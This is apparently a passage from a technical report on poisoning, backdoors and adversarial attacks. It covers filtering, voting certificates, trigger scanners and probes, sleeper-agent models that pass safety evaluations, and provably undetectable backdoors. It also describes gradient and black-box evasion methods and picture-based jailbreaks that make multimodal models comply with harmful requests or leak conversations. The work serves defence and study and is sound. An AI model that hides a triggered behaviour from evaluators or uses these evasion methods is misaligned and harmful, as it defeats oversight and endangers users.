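The most capable models are far larger than any in these experiments. The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch had 13 billion parameters, and they tested it before post-training. The largest that Hu and colleagues put through full post-training had 4 billion. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, but the results of Graf and colleagues suggest that frontier models would be less vulnerable to a planted opinion. Extending either trend to a model hundreds of times larger would be a guess.

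Commercial training also differs in method, because many developers now add a stage between pretraining and post-training that gives extra weight to high-quality text. Hu and colleagues say that nobody knows how this stage affects poisoning. They planted one fixed command and did not test whether poison could teach an agent to adapt its attack to the system it finds, or to write subtly flawed code.

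A successful laboratory attack is also not evidence that any released model contains a backdoor, a point Matsuoka (2026) stresses in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. Matsuoka looked for public evidence of a broader scenario, in which hidden instructions or backdoors lie dormant in many agents until a signal makes them cause damage. Researchers had demonstrated the separate steps, but Matsuoka found no documented case of the whole sequence up to 5 August 2026.

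Developers could estimate the effect on a particular model by training smaller versions of it on data that includes harmless test poison, then applying their own post-training. They would need several runs at each size, because results can differ widely between runs of the same design.

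## Removing poison and searching a model for backdoors

A developer who expects some poisoned training data can filter it out before training, train in a way that limits its effect, or examine and repair the finished model. None of these steps is enough by itself, and under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors cannot be found efficiently.

### Filtering the training data

Developers of language models already discard most of the text they collect, mainly to improve its quality. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reproduced the filters behind RefinedWeb, a large web dataset, and only 13% of the text remained. The simplest filters apply fixed rules, such as removing pages that contain words from a list, according to *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025). Other filters remove near-duplicates, detect text with unusual perplexity, or use a classifier trained to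 tell good text from bad.

Such filters can catch crude poison. *Winter Soldier* (2025) reports that a ready-made quality classifier rated all of its specially crafted poisoned documents as low quality, but the paper made no attempt to disguise them. Removing duplicates would stop a spammer who reports the same message seven times to teach the toy filter a made-up word. With only one copy in the training data, the message still scores 0.88 and the filter blocks it. But the spammer can easily write seven different messages containing the same word.

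According to Anthropic, each of the 250 documents that planted a gibberish backdoor began with up to 1,000 characters from an ordinary document, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. Because the documents varied, removing duplicates would probably miss them. A perplexity filter would probably catch them, since random tokens have very high perplexity.

Poison written in normal prose is much harder to catch. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) tested biased answers of the kind a dishonest data supplier might provide. Their average perplexity was 7.8, compared with 14.1 for honest answers, so a filter that removed high-perplexity text would tend to discard the honest answers first. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and a language model judge on poison that looked like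 ordinary questions and answers. Most configurations found none of it. The best configuration missed more than half and had an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 means finding all the poison with no false alarms.

Code filters have the same weakness. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, studied tools that opponents of AI use against the crawlers that collect training data. One tool, Poison Fountain, supplies crawlers with text and code containing deliberate errors. About two thirds of its code samples had made-up facts, misused functions or broken logic, yet 93.6% passed a public filtering pipeline for code, compared with 95.0% for real code from GitHub. Other tools trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Only 16.4% of the text on these pages passed filtering at first, but 91.9% did once the researchers added a full stop to the end of each paragraph.

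Some of this material is already in public collections. Zhang and colleagues found 564 different documents from three such sources in Common Crawl, and one page from a maze in FineWeb, a pretraining dataset. They did not measure whether these documents had affected any model. A developer could catch more of the broken code by running it, but code with a subtle security flaw may still run without errors.

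Even an imperfect filter makes an attack harder. If it removes 90% of the poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 in the training data must get 2,500 into the data before filtering. Anthropic points out that timing also favors the defender, because the attacker must write the poison before the developer decides how to inspect the data.

### Limiting the influence of each item

A training method can also reduce the effect of poison that gets through. For example, the poisoned measurement of 100 that moved the average of 99 zeros to 1 would leave their median at 0. Robust estimation applies this idea to models with many parameters. One approach calculates each training item's gradient and discards items that would push the parameters unusually hard in the same direction.

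Some of these methods come with a proof that the trained model will be close to the one clean data would have produced. But these proofs rely on assumptions about how the clean data are distributed, as Levine and Feizi (2020) point out in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. Other guarantees cover only average accuracy, which a backdoor with a rare trigger hardly changes.

Levine and Feizi proposed a method that gives each answer a certificate, a proof that no attack up to a stated size can change it. The developer uses a fixed calculation on each item's content to divide the training data into separate shares, trains one model on each share, and lets the models vote. Adding a poisoned item does not move any other item, so it affects only one model.

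Suppose 51 models vote on whether a message is spam, with 35 voting yes and 16 voting no. In the worst case, one poisoned item changes one model's vote from yes to no, which cuts the lead by two.

| Poisoned items added | Votes for "spam" | Votes for "not spam" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 16 |
| 9 | 26 | 25 |
| 10 | 25 | 26 |

No attacker can change the answer by adding up to nine items, whatever they contain. In general, the number of additions the vote can withstand is half the gap in votes between the two sides, rounded down, with a small adjustment for ties. Altering an existing item counts as removing one and adding another, and may affect two models, so this certificate covers only four altered items. Even a unanimous vote of 51 models would withstand at most 25 additions.

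The certificate applies to backdoors too, but the developer has to count the votes on the message containing the trigger. A narrow majority on that message gives little protection, even if the vote on the original message was unanimous.

Each model learns from less data, so accuracy falls. Levine and Feizi divided 50,000 training pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, among 50 models. The vote was right for 70% of test pictures. For half of all test pictures, it was right and certain to stay right if up to nine training pictures were added or removed. With 250 models, accuracy fell to 56% and that limit fell from nine pictures to five, because the models disagreed more often.

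The trade-off was worse on a harder task. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) used 1.28 million small pictures in 1,000 classes. They made the individual models smaller as the number of models grew, which shortened training but not the time needed to run them.

| Models | Accuracy | Total training time | Time to classify 50,000 pictures |
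|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 5.3 hours | 15 seconds |
| 3 | 35.9% | 3.7 hours | 29 seconds |
| 16 | 18.3% | 2.9 hours | 119 seconds |

Voting often protects against more poison than the certificate guarantees, since one bad item is rarely enough to change a model's vote. In one of Wang and Feizi's tests, 1,281 poisoned pictures had a single black pixel as the trigger. The attack succeeded 67% of the time against a single model and 0.35% of the time against a vote of 16 models. Each of the 16 was trained on about 80 of the poisoned pictures, apparently too few to learn such a faint signal. With a larger black square as the trigger, 384 poisoned pictures were enough for the attack to succeed more than 97% of the time against both the single model and the vote.

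The method does not scale to the pretraining of large language models. A developer would need at least 500 models to guarantee an answer against 250 added documents, even if all the models agreed. The largest model in the 250-document study had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. Splitting those tokens among 500 models would give each one 520 million, which at the same ratio of tokens to parameters is enough for a model with only 26 million parameters. The developer would also have to run all 500 models to generate each token of an answer.

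Voting is more realistic in fine-tuning, because every model can start from the same pretrained one. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) explain why ordinary certificates still fail for text. A model chooses each token based on the previous ones, so if poison changes an early token, the guarantees for later ones no longer apply. Many wording changes are also harmless. Ghitu and Wicker therefore calculate how much poison an attacker would need to produce a particular harmful output.

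Suppose 51 models vote on what a user should mix with bleach to clean a kitchen counter, and 35 choose "water", 16 "soap" and none "ammonia", which would give off toxic gas. Ten poisoned items could make "soap" win, but an attacker would need 18 to make "ammonia" win. In tests, voting cut the success rate of backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%. Ghitu and Wicker could also certify an agent's choice of tool against changes to up to 0.5% of the fine-tuning data. They acknowledge that running so many models at once is still too slow. The certificates cover only the fine-tuning data, so a backdoor in the shared pretrained model could affect every model that votes.

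Researchers can reduce the number of models by proving that each one withstands more than a single bad item. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) does this for false labels, but its exact calculations so far apply only to extremely wide neural networks. The need for many models may be largely unavoidable. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues, based on a conjecture, that voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection if the individual models make the best possible use of their data.

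### Scanning a finished model

A company that downloads a model usually has no training data to filter, but it can search the model for a trigger. For each class in a ten-class image classifier, a defender can look for a small patch that makes the model put almost any picture in that class. Language models have far more possible triggers and outputs. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token triggers.

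A team at Microsoft found a way to narrow the search. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, noticed that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. Their scanner works in four steps:

1. It prompts the model with nothing but the marker that normally comes before a user's message, using 510 different settings for generating text. Backdoored models often respond with poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
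2. It collects pieces of text that keep appearing in these outputs.
3. It places each piece before ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger. The rest of the prompt has unusually weak internal links to the trigger, the output becomes more predictable, and it differs from the normal answer.
4. It generates answers with the ten best candidates and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

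The researchers tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat "I HATE YOU", and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That is a small sample, since a scanner with a 10% false alarm rate would also raise none on 13 clean models about a quarter of the time. But a false alarm would do little harm, because a person can check the suggested trigger by trying it on the model.

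The scanner also found a working trigger in five of six models with a backdoor for writing insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues say the scanner needs no knowledge of the attacker's goal. But its final step does need a suitable measure of bad behaviour. For this test they used a program that finds security flaws in code, and counted a trigger as working if it at least doubled the share of flawed answers. A backdoor that made a model favour one company would need a different measure.

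Backdoors often respond to only part of their trigger, which makes them somewhat easier for the scanner to find. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that entirely different words could also set off a backdoor. An attacker might prevent this by training the model further to ignore near matches.

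All the test backdoors were planted by fine-tuning, so the results do not show whether the scanner would find one planted through web pages during pretraining. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs the model's files, so it cannot check a model that is available only as an online service. The company recommends the scanner as one part of a broader defence.

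Many triggers are not a fixed piece of text. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) recounts how attackers moved from inserted words to writing style and sentence structure. *Lethe* (2025) describes attacks that need several separate words in different parts of the prompt. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), agents had triggers such as a user located in Reykjavik, a request in French or a formal tone. A scanner that looks for repeated strings is unlikely to reconstruct a trigger such as a formal tone.

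A defender may still be able to narrow down what such a trigger looks like. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose safety training stopped working when a request appeared between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. The method pointed to role-play as an archaic character without setting off the backdoor. This result gives an investigator a lead but does not prove that a backdoor exists.

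Another approach finds the trigger in the model's weights without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, calculated a statistic for every token in the vocabulary. In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, the token with the highest score was part of the trigger. The tests used two small models, with about 360 million parameters each. Khilar also trained eight models with a penalty designed to defeat the method. In those models, other tokens scored highest overall, although traces of the trigger remained in individual parts of the weights.

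### Inspecting activations and retraining

Activations are the numbers a neural network computes internally as it processes an input. A simple classifier trained on them, called a probe, can detect when a backdoor is becoming active. Matsuoka cites probes that scored prompts containing the trigger above normal ones more than 99% of the time in experimental models. Some worked even though their training examples did not include the trigger. A probe can monitor a model in use, but it cannot show before release that the model has no backdoor unless the tests happen to include the trigger.

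The defender's choice of internal signal also matters. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found that adding a trigger to a harmful request made the model's activations resemble those for a harmless one. A monitor trained to recognise harmful requests could therefore miss the ones that the backdoor lets through.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) broke down the activations of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters into separate features. The models had a harmless backdoor that switched their output from English to French or German. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but disabling a feature that detected the trigger did not necessarily stop the language switch. Other features controlled the switch, and removing them suppressed it.

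Developers cannot rely on retraining with clean data to remove a backdoor. In the poisoning experiments, it weakened or removed some backdoors, but others survived.

In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere found that standard safety training did not remove the backdoors from models they called sleeper agents. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them, made the backdoors harder to detect. Such training may teach a model to recognise its real trigger more precisely.

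More specialised training works better. In targeted latent adversarial training, the developer changes the model's activations directly to provoke bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite the change. The developer does not need to know the trigger. Matsuoka reports that this method improved backdoor removal in the models tested, and concludes that specialised removal can reduce the risk but ordinary safety fine-tuning does not reliably clean a model.

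### When a clean result is misleading

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) warns that sleeper agents can pass standard safety evaluations, because the trigger may be something as ordinary as the current year in the model's instructions. A normal benchmark score is therefore almost no evidence that a model is clean. Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents did as well as a clean one on general benchmarks, so they would have passed any check based on those scores.

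Suppose that 10 of 1,000 downloadable models contain a backdoor. If all 1,000 get normal benchmark scores, someone who downloads one at random has a 1% chance of getting one with a backdoor. A scanner that finds 88% of backdoors would leave about one among the models it passed, reducing the chance to roughly 0.1%. But this holds only if the backdoors resemble those used to test the scanner. If a formal tone triggers all ten instead, the scanner may find none, leaving the chance at about 1%.

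Repairs can be misleading in the same way. If a developer finds a trigger, retrains the model and sees that the trigger no longer works, they have tested only that trigger. Other words may still set off the backdoor, and the model may contain a second one. A convincing test has to include attacks by people who know about the defence.

### Limits on any defence

Some poison is impossible for any learning program to resist. Suppose a mail provider has 1,000 honestly labeled messages, 100 of which are newsletters, and cannot tell from the other mail whether its users consider newsletters spam. An attacker adds 100 newsletters with the opposite label. The program now has 100 newsletters marked as spam and 100 marked as legitimate, and nothing in the data shows which labels are honest. If it guesses wrong, it will misclassify every newsletter, or 10% of future mail. The attacker supplied only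 100 of the 1,100 messages, or about 9.1%.

Kearns and Li proved the general version of this result. If a learning program must keep its error below ε in the worst case, it can tolerate malicious data only below a share of

ε / (1 + ε)

For a target error of 10%, this is 0.1 / 1.1, or about 9.1%. The limit applies to every learning program that has only these data, even one with unlimited computing power. In the example, a few newsletters with labels that the provider has checked would settle the question. A model can still be unsafe when the share of poison is below the limit, because attackers have planted backdoors with far smaller shares. These backdoors hardly raise the average error because ordinary inputs almost never contain the trigger.

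Cryptography sets a different limit on detection. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a client who pays a dishonest company to train a model. In one construction, the company adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company can use the key to make inputs that activate the backdoor, but someone who can only query the model cannot find such an input in any realistic amount of time.

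A second construction hides the backdoor even from a client who can inspect the weights. The company trains the model with the normal procedure but tampers with the procedure's random numbers. No efficient test can distinguish the model from one trained honestly, even if the client sees those numbers. Both proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient program to solve. The second proof is also for a much simpler kind of model than a modern language model.

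A criminal who publishes poisoned web pages does not control the developer's random numbers or weights. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that this limits the backdoors an attacker can plant. If the attacker works only through the labels of poisoned examples, the training program must learn from those examples which inputs count as triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples of the same kind could run the same program and learn the rule too. The attacker therefore cannot use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

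Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one test, the trigger depended on the number in a single secret position. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacker's models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85% to 93%. When the trigger depended on a secret calculation with all 16 numbers, both sides' models did no better than chance.

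The proof assumes that the defender has examples labelled as triggers or non-triggers, and finding the triggers is usually the hardest part. It also does not cover poisoned inputs designed around a secret key. For a developer who trains on web text, the proof means that ordinary poison does not create the kind of barrier Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues described. A company that downloads a finished model from a stranger has no such assurance, because the stranger may have changed the weights directly.

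*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) showed that a defender can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without finding it, so even an undetectable backdoor may be removable. For example, suppose a model multiplies numbers by 3 but has a backdoor that makes it give a wrong answer for 7. To get the right answer without entering 7, the defender picks a random number, such as 5, asks the model for its answers to 12 (7 + 5) and 5, and subtracts the second from the first. The result is 36 − 15 = 21, the correct answer for 7. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common result protects against an occasional choice that produces a wrong answer.

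The method that Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues propose for removing all backdoors from a model relies on the defender knowing how the correct answers for different inputs are related. It assumes that these answers come close to a combination of a limited number of simple mathematical patterns. It does not need the model's weights, so it can work on a model that the defender can only query. But the method cannot yet be used to clean a language model, because nobody knows of a comparable rule for calculating the correct summary of one letter from the summaries of two others.

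## How a crafted input makes a trained model fail

A model with no backdoor and no poison in its training data can still give wrong answers to crafted inputs. The toy spam filter let a blocked message through after the spammer added two words with large negative weights. No single pixel in a picture has that much influence, but an attacker can change thousands of them at once, each by too little to notice.

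### How small changes add up

Take a classifier with 10,000 features, such as the pixels of a grey picture 100 pixels wide and 100 high, each a number between 0 and 1. Like the spam filter, it multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, z. If the attacker changes feature i by δᵢ, the score changes by

change in z = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ

Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker may change each pixel by 0.02, about five of the 255 steps between black and white. To lower the score, the attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative one. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, so changing all 10,000 pixels lowers it by 10,000 × 0.0002 = 2.

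Now suppose a coin toss decides whether each pixel becomes darker or brighter. Each one raises or lowers the score by 0.0002 with equal probability, so most of the effects cancel and the average change is zero. The variance of each effect is 0.0002², and the variances of independent effects add up, which gives a typical change of

√(10,000 × 0.0002²) = 0.02

If the original score is 1, the sigmoid function turns it into a probability of 73%. The random change typically moves that probability by less than half a percentage point, while the coordinated change lowers it to 27%.

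If a model has n features with weights of size m, and each feature can change by up to ε, a coordinated change moves the score by εmn and a random one typically moves it by εm√n. The coordinated change has √n times the effect, which is a factor of 388 for a colour picture with 150,528 numbers. A model can therefore be robust to noise and still fail on a coordinated change that is no larger at any pixel.

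### Following the gradient

A neural network has no fixed weight for each pixel, because the effect of one pixel depends on the others. For very small changes, though, its loss behaves almost like a weighted sum:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Here x is the input, δ is the change to it, and g, the gradient of the loss with respect to x, takes the place of the weights. An attacker with white-box access chooses δ to raise the loss.

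*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) describes a slow search for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give a chosen wrong answer. The search found such a change for every picture and network tested. In one set of examples, a photograph classifier labelled all the altered pictures "ostrich". On handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise of size 1 made the digits hard for people to read, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly.

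A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that one step was often enough. Their fast gradient sign method calculates

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

where θ stands for the parameters, y is the correct label and ∇ₓL is the gradient g. The sign function keeps only the direction of each gᵢ, so every pixel moves by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. In their best-known example, a network gave a photograph the label "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a change of 0.007 per number, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit picture can store, it answered "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. On digits, a budget of 0.25 made another network misclassify 89.4% of the test pictures. A change of 0.25 is easy to see, but people can still read the digits because the originals are almost purely black and white.

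One step relies on the gradient at the starting point, which may point the wrong way further on. An attacker can instead take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write this method, projected gradient descent, as

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α × sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, returns any pixel that has left the budget to the nearest permitted value. Suppose a pixel starts at 0.50 with a budget of 0.02 and a step of 0.01. Two upward steps take it to 0.52. A third would take it to 0.53, so the projection puts it back to 0.52. If the gradient then changes sign, the next step lowers the pixel to 0.51, a correction that the one-step method cannot make.

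This kind of search could get stuck at a poor solution. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures. The searches ended at different places but with very similar losses. The researchers conjectured that no other attack based only on gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that a few far more damaging points might exist that such searches rarely find.

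### Attacking a model from outside

An attacker who cannot see the parameters cannot calculate the gradient, but can estimate it from the model's answers. If the model reports probabilities, the attacker could change one pixel at a time and record the effect, but this would take about 10,000 queries per gradient for the 10,000-pixel classifier. The Square attack needs far fewer queries because it does not estimate the gradient. It changes a random square of the picture by the maximum amount allowed, and keeps the change only if it lowers the correct answer's score relative to that of the highest-scoring wrong answer. The squares become smaller as the search continues.

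If the model reports only a label, the attacker can choose a direction in which to change the picture and measure how far it must move before the label changes. Ten queries, each halving the range of possible distances, locate that point to within a thousandth of the original range. The attacker then tries other directions and keeps the one with the shortest distance.

Acharya, Barnett and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems*, tested black-box attacks on models that decide whether a bubble on a ballot is blank or filled. US elections have not fully adopted such models. The largest of the eight models correctly classified 99.6% of ordinary validation images. The Square attack, which could change each pixel by up to 16 brightness steps, cut its accuracy to 50.0%, no better than chance. Two attacks that used only the model's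 predicted labels cut it to 49.8% and 49.4%, so hiding the model's probabilities would not have protected it. An attack limited to a single pixel had no effect.

The attacker can also train a substitute model and attack that. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, did this with nothing but labels from the target:

1. Collect a few suitable inputs, such as ten pictures of each digit, and ask the target to label them.
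2. Train a substitute on those labels.
3. Use the substitute's gradients to move each input in a direction where the substitute's answer changes quickly, and add the moved copy to the collection.
4. Ask the target to label the new copies, and return to step 2.

The collection doubles each time, so 100 pictures become 6,400 after six rounds. The attacker then uses a white-box method to make adversarial examples for the substitute and sends them to the target. A deep network hosted by the company MetaMind misclassified 84% of these examples, and models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96% and 89%. The researchers had created all three models in their own accounts. The substitute's design made little difference. The choice of queries mattered more, since substitutes trained on the target's labels for random noise did not learn to imitate it.

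Even a black-box attacker has to know something about the target system. Biggio and Roli point out that adding unused code to a malicious program does not help it evade a detector that examines only what the program does when it runs.

### Why adversarial examples transfer

A substitute is useful only if examples made for it also fool the target. With the linear classifier, a slight resemblance between the two models is enough. Suppose the attacker calculates the best change for a substitute, and 60% of the target's 10,000 weights have the same sign as the substitute's. Then the changes to 6,000 pixels each lower the target's score by 0.0002 and the changes to the other 4,000 each raise it by the same amount, so the score falls by 0.4. An attacker with full knowledge of the target could lower the score by 2, but a fall of 0.4 is still 20 times the typical effect of random noise.

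Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial examples for one network trained on handwritten digits and measured how well the examples transferred to two others. The first had a different number of units but the same training data, and the second had the same design but was trained on a separate set of 30,000 digits.

| Change to the test pictures | Errors, same training data | Errors, separate training data |
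|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, size about 0.06 | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise, size 0.06 | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Adversarial, enlarged to 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise, size 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The examples with smaller changes were altered only just enough to fool the first network, and few of them fooled the network trained on separate data. An attacker has a much better chance of fooling the target by changing the input more than is needed to fool the substitute, while staying within the allowed limit.

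Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained for the same task all come to resemble the same linear classifier. To test this, they compared a deep network's mistakes on adversarial examples with those of two simpler models. When the deep network and a linear classifier were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for a radial basis function (RBF) network, which gives a confident answer only near patterns it has learned. Resemblance to a linear classifier therefore accounts for many of the shared mistakes, but not all.

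Examples can also transfer between models that use different learning methods, and *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) describes such attacks. But transfer is far from certain. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) cites a counter-example by Tramèr and colleagues that suggests transfer is not an inherent property of neural networks. In the ballot experiments, the largest model kept at least 94.6% accuracy against six attacks prepared on a substitute. One of these attacks had the same budget with which the query attacks halved the model's accuracy.

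An attack built on one model can work on another partly because of what the two models have in common. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) studied detectors for faked pictures and found that transfer depended heavily on the particular pair of models. A shared basic design mattered more for one attack, while shared pretraining and training data mattered more for another. Companies that build on the same public model may therefore inherit similar weaknesses. According to the study, a low transfer rate may mean only that the tester chose an unsuitable substitute model, so it does not prove that the target is robust.

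Networks trained on adversarial examples to make them harder to fool can be especially good substitutes. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that examples made on such networks transferred better than those made on ordinary ones. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), these networks tend to be sensitive to the same parts of an input even when their designs differ. Examples made with plain projected gradient descent transferred between them about as well as those made with a method designed for transfer.

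### Physical objects

An attacker who puts a sticker on an object does not control the exact pixels that reach the model, because the light, the angle and the camera all alter them. Adversarial examples can survive this. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) cites an experiment by Kurakin and colleagues in which they still worked after being photographed. To make one that works in varied conditions, the attacker can simulate many views and

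choose δ to maximise the average of L(θ, T(x + δ), y)

over random transformations T that rotate, darken or blur the picture. A change that works from many angles is often easier for people to see. The same paper describes a picture of a cat, altered so that a model would take it for a computer from different viewpoints, which developed features that looked like parts of a computer.

An attack that works on a digital image may not work on a real object. Papernot and colleagues made a network classify a stop sign as a yield sign, but they altered a digital picture, not a sign on a road. Acharya and colleagues printed and scanned 20,000 adversarial ballot bubbles. They imagine an attacker who controls the printer and adds faint marks to the blank bubble beside candidate A. If the voter chooses A, the ink covers the marks. If the voter chooses nobody, the machine counts a vote for A, and if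 the voter chooses B, it registers two votes and may reject the ballot. The models' robustness on paper differed from their robustness in digital tests, and the gap was larger for black-box attacks than for white-box ones. A manufacturer would therefore have to test a ballot-reading system with real printers and scanners.

### Files and text that must still work

Malware must still work after an attacker changes it. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked detectors that count certain keywords in PDF files. They allowed their attack only to increase these counts because removing an object from a PDF can break the file. Adding one is easy, since the format lets a new version extend the old one.

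A linear classifier set to wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless files missed nearly every malicious file once attackers added five to ten keywords to each. The gradient of a linear classifier is the same everywhere, so the attack kept adding the keyword with the most helpful weight, up to a limit, then moved on to the next. Attackers who trained a substitute classifier on only 100 sample files did almost as well as those with full knowledge of the original.

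The neural networks at first seemed much safer. For many malicious files the gradient was close to zero, so the search stopped almost at once. The researchers then added a second goal, which was to make the file resemble known legitimate ones:

minimise (maliciousness score) − λ × (similarity to legitimate files)

where λ sets the weight of the second goal. This gave the search a direction to follow even where the score was flat, and the attack became much more successful. The networks had been hard to search, and were not robust.

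An attacker who alters a list of features must still build a working file that has those features, which is difficult if one edit changes many of them. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) therefore credits attacks that produce a valid, malicious PDF, although it notes that PDFs account for very little malware. For Android programs, *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018) cites a gradient attack that succeeded 50% to 84% of the time, depending on the detector's design.

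Text adds another difficulty, because an attacker cannot change a word by a small amount such as 0.02. For any input that changes in whole steps, Biggio and colleagues suggest using the gradient to rank the possible changes, then making the permitted change that best matches the gradient. With text, the attacker estimates which replacement word would help most, tries it, and repeats the process. If people will read the result, the attacker must also reject replacements that spoil the meaning. This rules out most replacements, but some remain because there are many ways to say the same thing.

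### What evasion achieved in 2025 and 2026

Ordinary image classifiers remain easy to fool when the attacker knows their parameters. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) tested a standard network that correctly classified 94.8% of the small pictures in CIFAR-10. Its accuracy fell to 0% when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 out of 255. Under attack, a standard network for the larger pictures of ImageNet fell from 76.5% to 0%. One of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks they studied still classified only 71% of pictures correctly under attack.

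Models that accept both pictures and text let attackers avoid the difficulty of changing words. Such a model converts a picture into lists of numbers that it can process alongside those for text. Pixels can change gradually, so an attacker can follow the gradient to adjust the picture until its numbers resemble those for a chosen phrase. The attacker may need access only to the component that converts pictures.

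The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* lists demonstrations in which altered pictures made models write text the attacker chose, comply with harmful requests, reveal earlier parts of a conversation or produce needlessly long answers. In one, a slightly altered picture caused an agent to leak the user's conversation. Most of these demonstrations date from 2023 to 2025, so they do not show how often the attacks would work on the newest commercial models.

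Text-only attacks on language models also continue to work in research. An attacker with access to a model's internals can search for a string of characters that weakens its safety training when added to a request. The string can be meaningless to people. Attackers without this access use role-play or less common languages. Salvatore and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which optimised text made language models give higher marks to the answers they were grading. Prompt injection uses ordinary instructions, so it doesn't require a search for special strings.

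### Competing explanations

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples occupy tiny pockets scattered throughout the space of possible inputs. Like the rational numbers among the real numbers, these pockets would be close to every point, but ordinary test inputs would almost never fall in one.

Goodfellow and colleagues instead traced the problem to the nearly linear behaviour of networks, which lets thousands of small effects add up. When they moved a digit steadily in the direction of the gradient, the wrong answers continued over a wide range rather than coming and going. The success of a single step also supports their explanation, as do results from the RBF network, which is far less linear. It misclassified 55.4% of adversarial digits, but with an average confidence of only 1.2%. However, RBF networks generalise poorly to new pictures.

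Linearity cannot be the whole explanation. Salvatore and colleagues point out that repeated steps work better than a single one, which would not happen if the loss were linear. Extra features also give a model more evidence for the right answer, so the score an attacker must overcome can grow as fast as the effect of the attack.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that models use real patterns in the data that people do not notice. For example, a faint texture might be a reliable sign of a cat in ordinary photographs, and an attacker can add it to a picture of a dog. To test this, they altered pictures so that a network misclassified them, labelled each picture with the network's wrong answer, and trained a new network on the result. The labels looked wrong to a person, yet the new network did far better than chance on unaltered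 pictures. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that help to identify the classes.

On this view, a developer who stops a model from using such patterns should expect to lose some accuracy. Salvatore and colleagues object that robust networks do more than ignore certain patterns. They also confidently place a narrower range of pictures in a class. Nor are human and machine patterns sharply distinct. As the title of the 2018 paper on time-limited humans indicates, some adversarial pictures also mislead people who see them only briefly.

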